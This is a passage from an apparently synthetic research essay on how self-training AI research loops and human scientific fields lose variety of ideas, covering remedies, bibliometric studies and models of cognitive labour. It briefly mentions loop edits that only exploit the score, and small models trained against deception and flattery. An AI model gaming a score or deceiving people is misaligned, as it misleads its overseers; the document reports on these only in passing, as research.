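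DAPS reduced the loss of clusters by 69.1%, so a loop that would have lost 60% of them would lose about 19%. It also produced a relative increase of 83.7% in the share of the loop's gains that carried over to tests no part of the system had seen. Some of that improvement probably comes from the separate test in the third part, which can undo edits that only exploit the loop's score. Progress inside the loop was as fast as without DAPS or slightly slower. Raising the model's temperature, a common suggestion for increasing variety, did not help.

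Giving rare types extra weight works only if the model proposes them. If a type makes up 1% of proposals and the model writes eight candidates per step, the type will be missing from 92% of steps. The similarity check can block a useful refinement of an idea that has just succeeded.

The AI Scientist uses a related approach, keeping an archive of research directions. Yamada and colleagues say the system produces diverse ideas, but their main results measure the quality of its papers, not how much its ideas differ.

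### Parallel agents

Developers could also run several searches separately, so that a successful idea in one can't immediately displace the ideas in the others. This works only if the searches differ from the start. *Athanor* (2026) describes four AI agents that worked on post-training a model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of data, without comparing it with any alternative. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Of 447 available datasets, the agents looked at 43 and used 27.

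Attempts to diversify the team failed, and by the fourth day all four agents were refining one model. The agents could read each other's files from the start, so the experiment can't show whether they copied each other or shared a preference. But the paper cites a study of multi-agent systems by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that agents with the same model, software and context take very similar actions.

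Sharing scores can also make agents' ideas more alike. In the 10,000 automated experiments described in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents with a common leaderboard converged on one video model as their starting component. The entropy of the configurations they tried fell from about 2.8 after 400 experiments to 0.8 after 800. It then rose to about 3.8 after 1,800, which the paper attributes to diversity budgets that pushed the agents to explore again. Some of this entropy comes from settings such as batch size, so the measure overstates the variety of methods.

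*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives a more reassuring result. The researchers used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into families and measured their variety using entropy, which stayed roughly flat, declining slightly as scores rose. According to an appendix, most runs converged on one mechanism. Across the ten problems, broader exploration was not associated with better scores.

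This is evidence that a search can do well without much variety, at least for two days on problems with established benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about research where the first good method stops leading to improvements.

Chen and colleagues also gave each of 30 runs one idea written by an experienced safety researcher and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve performance. The agents could abandon the idea after a fair try, and both groups read the same literature first, so the starting points may not have differed for long. The test compared performance and gave each run only one idea, so it doesn't show whether assigning different directions to agents that share a leaderboard would keep them from converging.

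### Human papers and failed ideas

Mixing human work into the training data gives every family in that work a minimum share, as the earlier mathematics showed, but only if developers add it in every round. Zou and colleagues used human work only at the start, training their speedrun generator on contributors' changes, and the generator still narrowed under reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to have added human papers throughout a loop that retrains on research ideas. The nearest evidence is Wei and colleagues' image generator, which kept its ten classes nearly equal when 90% of each batch was real images.

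Keeping failed ideas is harder to assess, because the effect depends on how developers use them. If failed ideas get a low reward, the generator learns to avoid the kinds of ideas that often fail, as it did when Si and colleagues gave crashed runs a score of zero. Zou and colleagues instead trained their verifier on both failed and successful changes, but the generator that learned from its scores still produced a narrower range of ideas.

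A written record of failures might do more to keep ideas varied. The agents that Chen and colleagues used had a file of what they had tried and how it had scored, and they described each method in a short paper before seeing the result. Such a record could help an agent tell a bad idea from a bad implementation, and return to the idea later. He and colleagues' system also reports failures to the model, but neither group isolated the effect of this on variety in its main results.

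### Tests that retrained the generator

The remedies with tests on research ideas and those with tests over several rounds of retraining are mostly different ones.

| Remedy | What the test covered | Retraining of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| SPOD | Research and engineering ideas | 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the speedrun, with a fixed verifier |
| DAPS | Code changes in four research tasks | None in 500 search steps |
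| Verbalized sampling | Creative tasks and questions with many answers | None |
| DivAlign | Directions for 95 researchers | None |
| Partial solutions as hints | Mathematics problems | Four rounds |
| Reference data in every round | Small images | Repeated rounds |

SPOD's test is the most like the loop, since the generator learned repeatedly from rewards for its own ideas. But the verifier that gave those rewards was trained only once, on past changes, and the family averages used for the correction were also fixed. In a longer loop, both would go out of date. If attention changes average 3 when training begins and fall to 1.5 once the easy gains are gone, SPOD will still treat them as a high-scoring family and subtract reward from all but the best. A developer could measure the averages again each round, but this would require new experiments in every family, including those the generator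 now rarely proposes.

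## Data on the breadth of human research fields

Human researchers also crowd into a few topics, and did so long before language models existed. A fair comparison for a self-training loop is therefore a real human field, with its fashions and cautious referees. Several groups have used large databases of papers to measure how broad such fields are and whether AI tools are narrowing them.

### Why scientists choose familiar topics

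Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers a year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already well cited, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that when so many papers appear, readers and referees lack the time to take in unfamiliar ideas.

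This resembles the way reinforcement learning favours an answer with an early lead. It also implies that producing ideas faster could slow a field down if nobody can read them all. But citations measure attention, and a field could cite the same fifty papers every year while applying them to new problems. Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields were less likely to be disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. Researchers dispute that measure. Critics have argued that faults in the datasets partly explain a reported decline in disruption across science, and Park, Leahey and Funk (2026), who had reported the decline, replied in *Nature*.

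Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied how scientists choose problems. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking those that scientists had studied together. A new paper can return to a known link, or add a new chemical or a new link, sometimes between distant parts of the network. The riskier kinds of paper were rare, and the mix of strategies stayed stable over time. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of having nothing to publish.

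The reward that Si and colleagues gave their generator similarly discouraged risk, but some scientists take risks anyway. Foster and colleagues studied prizewinners in biomedicine and chemistry and concluded that the hope of extraordinary success explains much of the risky work that scientists do. Training a generator on its average reward does not create that incentive.

### AI research as a field

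In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to infer the themes of AI preprints from their text, then calculated how evenly the papers were spread over those themes. They found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the ethical and social consequences of AI, and on applications such as health.

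Klinger and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to keep supporting a second-best technology, because most of the benefit would go to others. This is plausible, but their data cannot show that companies caused the stagnation, since companies also move into topics that are already growing.

Much of the field's research has since shifted to language models. According to *LLLMs* (2025), they were the focus of more than 75% of papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, by the end of 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 445 ACL papers in its "large language models" topic in 2025, up from almost none before 2022. The second count is narrower because the paper puts related subjects, such as models that handle images as well as text, under separate topics.

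Over the same period, the number of ACL papers on older, task-specific topics stagnated, and their share fell because new researchers and new papers went to language models. A self-training loop with a fixed batch size cannot grow in this way, so extra proposals for one idea leave fewer places for the rest.

Research on a single subject can also be quite varied. *LLLMs* describes research on the limitations of language models as notably diverse.

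Evidence on the role of companies since 2020 is mixed. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that companies took part in 20.5% of research papers at a leading software engineering conference before language models arrived. Afterwards they took part in 23.4% of papers on language models and 16.9% of other papers, or 19.3% overall, so they shifted toward language models without increasing their share of all papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that universities and companies write AI papers together less often than expected. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers who leave universities for industry tend to publish less novel work afterwards, though companies may keep their most novel work private.

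### Papers that use AI tools

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 to find out whether AI tools narrow the sciences that adopt them. The study covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

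They trained BERT, a small language model, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They first used examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then retrained the model on papers from a wider set of venues, which the first version had identified as mostly about AI. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 sampled papers, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on F1, which counts both missed papers and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. The model classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

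Hao and colleagues measured topical spread by turning each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers at random and calculated

*knowledge extent* = max<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*p<sub>i</sub>* − *c*‖,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of paper *i* and *c* is the average of all 1,000. Knowledge extent is thus the distance from the centre of the sample to its most remote paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

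The study measured engagement by taking all the papers that cite one original paper and counting how often they cite each other, as a share of the maximum possible. Ten such papers can have at most 45 citations among them, so nine citations would give an engagement of 20%.

| Comparison | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Knowledge extent of 1,000 papers | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among papers citing the same original | 22% lower |
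| Knowledge extent of one paper and those that cite it | 3.46% larger |
| Inequality of citations (0 is equal, 1 is most unequal) | 0.754, compared with 0.690 |
| Annual citations per paper | 98.7% higher |
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Years before a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33, compared with 8.70 |

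The smaller extent appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations, including funding priority and a topic's original impact, but only data availability seemed to matter much. Researchers use AI where large datasets already exist. This gives individual scientists a reason to adopt AI even if science as a whole would gain from wider exploration.

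### What the 4.63% means

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI shrinks the volume of topics studied by 4.63%, and many summaries repeat this. The figure comes from comparing two sets of papers, not from counting topics or measuring change over time. Adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one cannot reduce the range the broad one covers. Science as a whole narrows only if researchers write AI papers instead of more varied work, and the comparison cannot establish whether they do.

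Knowledge extent also depends on a single paper in each sample, the most remote one, so it is a poor measure of where the other 999 lie. However, Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower entropy, a measure that uses the whole distribution, so the evidence for concentration does not depend on outliers alone.

Commenters on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's blog, raised further objections. One from Google DeepMind, which makes AI tools for science, pointed out that a classifier trained on AI papers picks out papers with shared vocabulary, such as "neural network". That vocabulary would place the papers closer together in the embedding space whatever they were about. AI also suits some subjects better than others, so its users would cover a narrower area even if the tools had no effect on what anyone studied. One test would be to compare AI papers with papers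 that share another technique, such as electron microscopy.

The same commenter read the 3.46% figure as evidence of widening, because it suggests that scientists in many areas find AI papers useful. This could also explain the lower engagement, since biologists and geologists who use the same image classifier have no particular reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues interpret the lower engagement as "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on similar things without noticing. Among pairs of papers that share a source, they found that the closest pairs that do not cite each other are 76.51% closer than the closest pairs that do. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs that do not cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger sample will usually be closer by chance.

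Another commenter objected that the study's definition of AI includes logistic regression and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that are decades old. Both are among the 15 most common methods in the AI papers. The classifier labelled only 0.75% of papers as AI, too few to include every paper that uses these techniques, so the label probably depends on how authors describe their methods.

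Farrell replied that he reads the study by Hao and colleagues as a claim about how scientists currently use AI, not about what AI must do to science. He added that language models accelerate trends that already existed because of how science rewards people, but acknowledged that language models are not really the study's subject. Hao and colleagues date the generative AI era from 2023 and call their analysis of it preliminary. The most common methods they found were older ones such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Their results mostly concern tools that analyse data and do not propose research ideas.

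### What an observational study can attribute to AI

Scientists who adopt AI may have more money, data or ambition than those who do not, and any of these could raise their output. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for adopters, but they say they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI and scientific impact.

The way AI users are counted can also make them look more productive, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to be labelled as users. Suppose half of all scientists write 5 papers in a career and half write 20, every paper has the same 0.75% chance of an AI label, and one labelled paper makes someone an AI user. AI users would then average 16.9 papers and everyone else 12.1, even though AI has no effect on anyone's output. Hao and colleagues classified scientists this way in their career analysis,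 but they also checked the productivity result among researchers who published continuously, which should reduce this bias. Their estimate has changed with the data and methods. The study's first preprint, from December 2024, found that AI users published 67% more papers, not three times as many.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) states that a causal estimate for generative AI would need records of who used it and a credible account of how their work would have developed without it. The commenter from Google DeepMind cited a study closer to this standard. It found that AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures, helped researchers determine structures in less-studied areas. Google DeepMind supported that study financially. AlphaFold is also a specialised tool, so the result may not carry over to language models.

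### Other measurements of the same question

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works in 46 fields, using a language model to extract the sentences about methods from each abstract and classify whether the methods involved AI. In most fields, the share of works in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among others.

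This supports Hao and colleagues' finding without relying on distances between embeddings. However, AI itself can appear in the topics or text that the two studies used. For example, the database's topic list includes machine learning in medical imaging, and papers that use AI fall into such topics almost by definition.

Among 347,522 *PLOS ONE* articles, Castro-Torres and colleagues also detected AI use in 7,202 from the abstracts and in 26,390 from the full texts. They did not check the full-text method for false positives, but the gap suggests that studies of abstracts mostly compare papers that mention AI in the abstract with a group that includes many others that use AI without mentioning it there.

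Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied whole disciplines instead of AI users. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured the distance between random pairs of papers by comparing how often each word or technical term appeared. The distance is 0 for papers with identical frequencies and 1 for papers with no terms in common. They checked whether the trend in distance changed after 2022.

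- In physics and mathematics, diversity stayed practically flat.
- In computer science, it fell almost in a straight line throughout the period, and slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to the field's concentration on deep learning and generative AI.
- In health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, but removing 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles eliminated most of the fall.

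The biomedical result shows that a change in journal formatting can look like a loss of topics. The flat lines are weak evidence that nothing narrowed, because a discipline's average can hide narrowing within its subfields. If a discipline has 100 subfields of equal size, only 1% of random pairs of papers come from the same subfield. If the distances within every subfield fell by 10%, the discipline's average would fall by only about 0.1%, too little to see on a chart. The two large studies can also both be right, because a difference confined to 0.75% of papers would not be visible in data on a whole discipline.

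### What renews a human field

Human research fields narrow, but they also recover, and four features of research seem to help them recover. Developers can reproduce parts of each feature in a self-training loop.

Laboratories train their members in different methods and keep working on their own specialities. Klinger and colleagues recount that many of the central ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but worked at scale only in the 2010s, when suitable hardware existed. A filter that accepted only ideas that improved results at the time would have rejected these deep learning ideas for decades.

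A rare research direction is more likely to survive when a few specialists always pursue it than when every laboratory has a small chance of choosing it. Suppose one laboratory in 100 always pursues a certain direction and the other 99 never do. The direction has a 1% share and is certain to continue. If each of the 100 laboratories instead drew a direction at random from a shared source that gave this one the same 1% share, there would be a 37% chance that none of them chose it.

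A developer could copy this arrangement by running several generators separately, but the generators would need to differ in lasting ways. In Tang and Yang's data, using different models added only limited variety.

**Turnover of leading figures.** *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published a little over 8% more. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a subfield, so this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison between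 people who chose different tools.

The components of a self-training loop stay in place unless a developer removes them. Restarting the generator from its original weights only partly substitutes for a departure, because the accepted ideas carry over, as accepted solutions did in the mathematics experiments. The restarted model also begins with its old tendencies, whereas the newcomers in the study by Azoulay and colleagues were outsiders. A closer equivalent would also replace the filter and the accumulated ideas, and use a generator with different training data.

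A project that one funder rejects may appeal to another. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new lines of work.

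Developers could give separate loops different filters. Suppose one filter accepts 60% of ideas from family A and 40% from family B, and another does the reverse. If both loops start with equal shares of A and B, then after ten rounds of exact retraining, about 98% of each loop's ideas come from the family its filter accepts more often, but the two loops' combined ideas are still split equally. If both loops used the first filter, less than 2% of all ideas would come from family B. The benefit depends on the filters disagreeing, and AI reviewers from different companies tend to agree.

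An unexpected result can start a line of work that nobody had proposed. A loop that runs real experiments also produces unexpected results, but retraining on scores discards most of them. If a modified training recipe ends with a worse loss but learns unusually fast for the first five minutes, a person might investigate why, whereas the filter records a failure. A loop could keep the full results and let the generator read them, though experiments can reveal surprises only in what someone has decided to measure. Hao and colleagues make a related point when they call for AI systems that gather new kinds of data instead of only analysing existing data.

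### When many laboratories use the same models

Differences between laboratories do less to keep a field diverse if researchers everywhere turn to the same few models for ideas. James Evans, who worked on the study with Hao, told the radio station WYSO (2026) that one person relying on AI to suggest directions would be fine, but that everyone doing so would be a public goods problem. Each researcher gains from a quick, sensible suggestion, but the whole field loses the directions that nobody then pursues.

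AI use is likely to make studies share errors as well as topics. In a theoretical model, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) assumes that shared methods, data and models make the errors of different studies more alike, so that additional studies correct less. Independent laboratories that repeat an experiment can catch each other's mistakes, but they may all make the same mistake if they ask one AI model how to design it.

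There is little direct evidence that AI is already narrowing the range of research topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words became significantly more frequent after 2022, which fits wide use of language models for writing, but they found no matching abrupt change in topics. Researchers who let a model polish their prose may still choose their own questions. The commenter from Google DeepMind also argued that AI could free scientists' time for harder ideas and help them work in unfamiliar disciplines. To measure how AI affects researchers' choice of topics, a study would have to record which researchers asked a model for directions and what they worked on afterwards.

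### Comparing a field with one model's ideas

A human field contains thousands of people who have chosen different problems over many years, while a batch from one model usually answers one kind of request at one moment. The field could be broad even if every laboratory in it were as narrow as the model, as in the example of two loops with different filters. One laboratory's proposals would be a closer match for one model's batch, but those that never became papers are rarely public.

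By Tang and Yang's breadth figures, AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. This is not directly comparable with Hao and colleagues' 4.63% for papers that use AI, because the two studies measured different things. Tang and Yang averaged the distances between all pairs of ideas within small research areas, while Hao and colleagues took the distance to the most remote of 1,000 papers across a whole field. The studies also used different embeddings, and human scientists wrote the papers in both of the groups that Hao and colleagues compared.

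The speeds at which human fields and AI generators narrow are even harder to compare. Computer science has narrowed gradually over at least eleven years, long enough for critics to notice and for funders to respond. The generator that Si and colleagues trained came to rely almost entirely on two ideas within 68 rounds. How long 68 rounds would take depends on how quickly the developer can run experiments, and it could be far shorter than a research career.

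Human papers are also becoming a less independent comparison for a model's ideas, because those written after 2022 increasingly reflect help from language models. Older papers avoid this problem, but a current model was probably trained on many of them, and a good idea from 2015 may no longer be worth proposing.

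## Models of when a research community needs variety

A generator that abandons most of its method families may have learned which ones work. Measuring the breadth of a model's ideas or of a human field can't rule this out, because the measurements don't include what the abandoned families would have produced. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in human communities, using formulas and simulations to work out when a group should spread its effort rather than concentrate it.

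### When concentrating pays

Suppose each of eight method families has an independent 10% chance of holding a breakthrough, and that exploring a family always finds the breakthrough if there is one. Exploring all eight gives a 57% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>) of finding at least one, while exploring only two gives 19%. A generator that narrowed from eight families to two would lose two-thirds of its chance. This benefit of variety depends on independence. If all eight families rest on the same unproven assumption, they succeed or fail together, and exploring eight is no better than exploring one.

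The example also sets no limit on testing. Suppose the developer can test only 80 proposals, and each proposal in a family with a breakthrough has a 5% chance of finding it. The table gives the chance of at least one breakthrough under three assumptions about the best family. The other seven families each have a 10% chance of containing a breakthrough.

| Best family | All 80 proposals in the best family | Ten proposals in each family |
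|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of holding a breakthrough, like the rest | 10% | 28% |
| 30% chance of holding a breakthrough | 30% | 34% |
| Every proposal has a 2% chance of being a breakthrough | 80% | 39% |

In the middle row, spreading proposals out works better even though one family is three times as promising as the others. After 40 failures in that family, the chance that it holds anything drops from 30% to 5%, lower than for an untried family. An uneven split works better than an even one. With 31 proposals in the best family (39% of the total) and seven in each of the others, the chance of success is also 39%, so a top-family share that high is not in itself a sign of waste.

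In the last row, the developer knows that the best family works, so a failed proposal is just bad luck. Further attempts are as promising as the first, and concentrating on that family doubles the chance of success.

The need for variety also depends on whether the developer wants a high average or one excellent result. Suppose every idea in a steady family cuts training time by 2%, while 5% of ideas in a volatile family cut it by 20% and the rest do nothing. The steady family averages 2% and the volatile family 1%, but 50 volatile ideas have a 92% chance of including a 20% saving. Training on average reward would push a generator towards the steady family. This fits the speedrun experiment, where the average reward rose but the best reward showed no clear upward trend. If the savings can be combined, though, 50 steady ideas would cut training time by 64%, and 50 volatile ideas would cut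 it by about 40% on average.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build physical models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so everyone uses them. If that method can't solve the problem, the whole community fails.

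In one version of his calculation, *n* workers using a method have a chance *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kn*</sup>) of success, where *p* is the chance with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. If at most one method can succeed, the best number of workers for the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the total number of workers. When this exceeds *N*, everyone should use the better method.

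For example, let *p*<sub>1</sub> be 60%, *p*<sub>2</sub> be 20% and *k* be 0.05. A community of 20 should put everyone on the better method. A community of 100 should put 61 people on it and 39 on the other, which gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 choose the better method. The last few dozen workers add almost nothing to a crowded method. A loop that can test many ideas resembles the larger community, so it loses more from narrowing than a loop with a small budget does.

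The result changes if a method produces little until enough people work on it. Kitcher found that the community should split when each method can reach its full potential with less than half the workforce, but that everyone should join the better method when reaching full potential takes the entire workforce. Similarly, a family of ideas that needs 50 linked experiments before it shows any promise gains little from one proposal per round.

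He derived a similar condition for two rival theories, exactly one of which is true. Splitting the community is better when

*p* *u*<sub>2</sub> > (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>) *u*<sub>1</sub>.

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the theories' probabilities of being true, and *p* is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone on the true theory is worth *u*<sub>1</sub>, having everyone on the false one loses the same amount, and splitting up and settling the question is worth the smaller amount *u*<sub>2</sub>. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*<sub>2</sub> is half of *u*<sub>1</sub>, the community should keep working on both theories until one's probability of being true passes 62.5%, and then focus on that one.

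Kitcher also argued that selfish motives can produce a sensible division. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. Some people will then leave the crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. In the example with 100 chemists, they stop switching when 85 use the better method and 15 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 70%, which is below the ideal 74% but well above 60%.

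The reward that Si and colleagues used for the speedrun gave no incentive to explore less crowded families of ideas. A developer could imitate the prize in Kitcher's model by dividing each idea's reward by the number of ideas in the batch from the same family. However, Kitcher's chemists know each method's odds of success, while a developer would have to estimate them. Dividing the reward also would not solve another problem in his model, which is that nobody gains by being the first to switch to a method that needs many people before it shows results. Kitcher's solution is for a laboratory director to move a whole group at once. In a training loop, a developer could similarly assign a large block of proposals to a neglected family.

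### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who discover which approaches are worthwhile only by trying them. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid represents one way of studying a topic, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. Each scientist follows one of three rules. Controls ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope, followers prefer squares that others have visited, and mavericks prefer unvisited ones.

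Ten mavericks found both hilltops in 99% of runs, after 80 steps on average. Ten controls did so in 95% of runs but took 6,075 steps, and ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of hill squares the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks prompt followers to explore, and that the best community would probably mix the two.

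Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that programming errors caused much of the difference in these results. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time, and followers stepped back and forth between two squares because the code let them return to a visited square of equal height. The results are therefore a weaker warning than they seem about retraining a generator on accepted ideas, which makes it something of a follower.

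In the corrected simulations, ten followers found both hilltops 79% of the time, ten mavericks 75% and ten controls every time. Mavericks also no longer stimulated followers to explore more. 100 followers explored 23% of the hill squares on their own and 21% when Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks. The whole improvement came from the mavericks' own exploration.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists who work on different approaches and scientists who choose their approaches by different rules. A community can have the first kind of variety without the second. They simulated a swarm in which everyone follows the same rule of steering away from any colleague who comes too close. With 100 scientists, the swarm found both hilltops in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. Swarm members also had a small chance at each step on a hill of guessing the way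 to the top, so the comparison is not quite even. The result still suggests that a single generator could explore widely, without a team of different models, if something in the loop discouraged crowding.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's results came from implausible modelling choices, and built another landscape in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help under some conditions.

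The shape of the landscape may matter more than the mix of scientists. Alexander and colleagues also tried a landscape in which an approach is a list of yes/no choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. Simulated scientists changed one choice at a time and kept any improvement. In some runs, they also copied every improvement that any of them found.

When a small change to an approach could alter its value unpredictably, copying hardly affected the final quality. With 96 choices that each depended on eight others, quality was 0.68 without copying and 0.70 with it. When similar approaches had similar values, copying cut the average number of steps from 995 to 253.

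Retraining a model on its accepted ideas is a form of copying, because it carries successful changes into later proposals. It should help most when an improvement to one recipe also improves others, and least when success depends on an unusual combination. Alexander and colleagues stress that nobody knows which of these cases real research resembles, which limits how much a developer can rely on any of these simulations.

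### Shared evidence

A community can also abandon a good direction because everyone reacts to the same misleading result. In a simulation by Zollman (2007), doctors choose between an old treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one actually succeeds 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives the preferred treatment to 1,000 patients per round, and updates that opinion using their own and their colleagues' results. If everyone returns to the old treatment, no one gathers more evidence about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

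Misleading results are common when the difference is this small. The new treatment will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can persuade them all to abandon the new treatment. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some of them continue testing it. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to be right.

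Research on ulcers is a real example. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist published a study of stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria could not live there. He had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. For about the next twenty years, most researchers set aside the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that they do, and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

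A self-training loop is a fully connected community, because one generator learns from all the results. Once the generator stops proposing ideas from one family, the loop gets no new evidence about that family.

But isolation helps less when the problem is easier or the group is larger. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches point the wrong way. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the connected group took an average of 20 rounds and the ring took 1,977.

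A loop that tests thousands of ideas may still have too little evidence about a single family to be in the safe range. If a generator makes 128 proposals per round, a family with a 1% share gets about 13 tests in ten rounds. Even if 12% of the family's ideas would beat the baseline, there is a 19% chance that none of the 13 does. The loop therefore has the least evidence about the families it is most likely to drop.

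Rosenstock and colleagues prefer communities in which some people keep testing the option that looks worse, and do not recommend hiding results from researchers. They also reran a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers try the less promising option a fixed share of the time. Isolated groups did better when that share was 5%, but connected groups did better when it was 35%. These differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

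A developer could reserve part of every batch for families of ideas that the generator rates poorly and train on all the results together. Stubborn researchers help in a similar way, because they keep testing an unpopular option after others give up. But if researchers are both stubborn and isolated, the community may never agree on the better option.

Variety can also last longer if the group is less strict about what it copies. *Better than Best* describes simulations in which groups whose members copy a random solution better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one available. In a loop where a model trains on its own accepted ideas, the equivalent would be to train equally on every idea that beats the baseline instead of favouring the top scorers.

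*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many features that help groups, including sparse contacts, reluctance to change and errors in communication, work because they keep solutions varied while the group is still deciding. The variety is meant to be temporary. These models therefore support a generator settling on one family of ideas after a fair trial of the others. Rosenstock and colleagues found that a period of temporary variety was needed in all the models they examined.

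### Loops where narrowing is cheap

A narrowed loop should do little harm when it is adjusting the settings of a fixed training recipe. Tests are quick and fairly reliable, small savings can often be combined, and the developer soon learns which settings matter. Narrowing is riskier in the search for a new architecture, because the developer doesn't know whether a given family of designs contains anything useful, one large success may outweigh many small ones, and a short test may not separate a promising design from a mediocre one. Narrowing that was safe at first can also become harmful once the easy gains from the favourite family run out.

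Keeping some exploration often lowers the chance of a breakthrough only slightly, if at all, because the last proposals in a favourite family add little. In the earlier example with 80 proposals and one family with a 30% chance, moving 14 proposals from that family to the other seven, two to each, would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 30% to 34%. If the favourite family is known to produce a breakthrough in 2% of proposals, the same move would lower the chance from 80% to about 75%.
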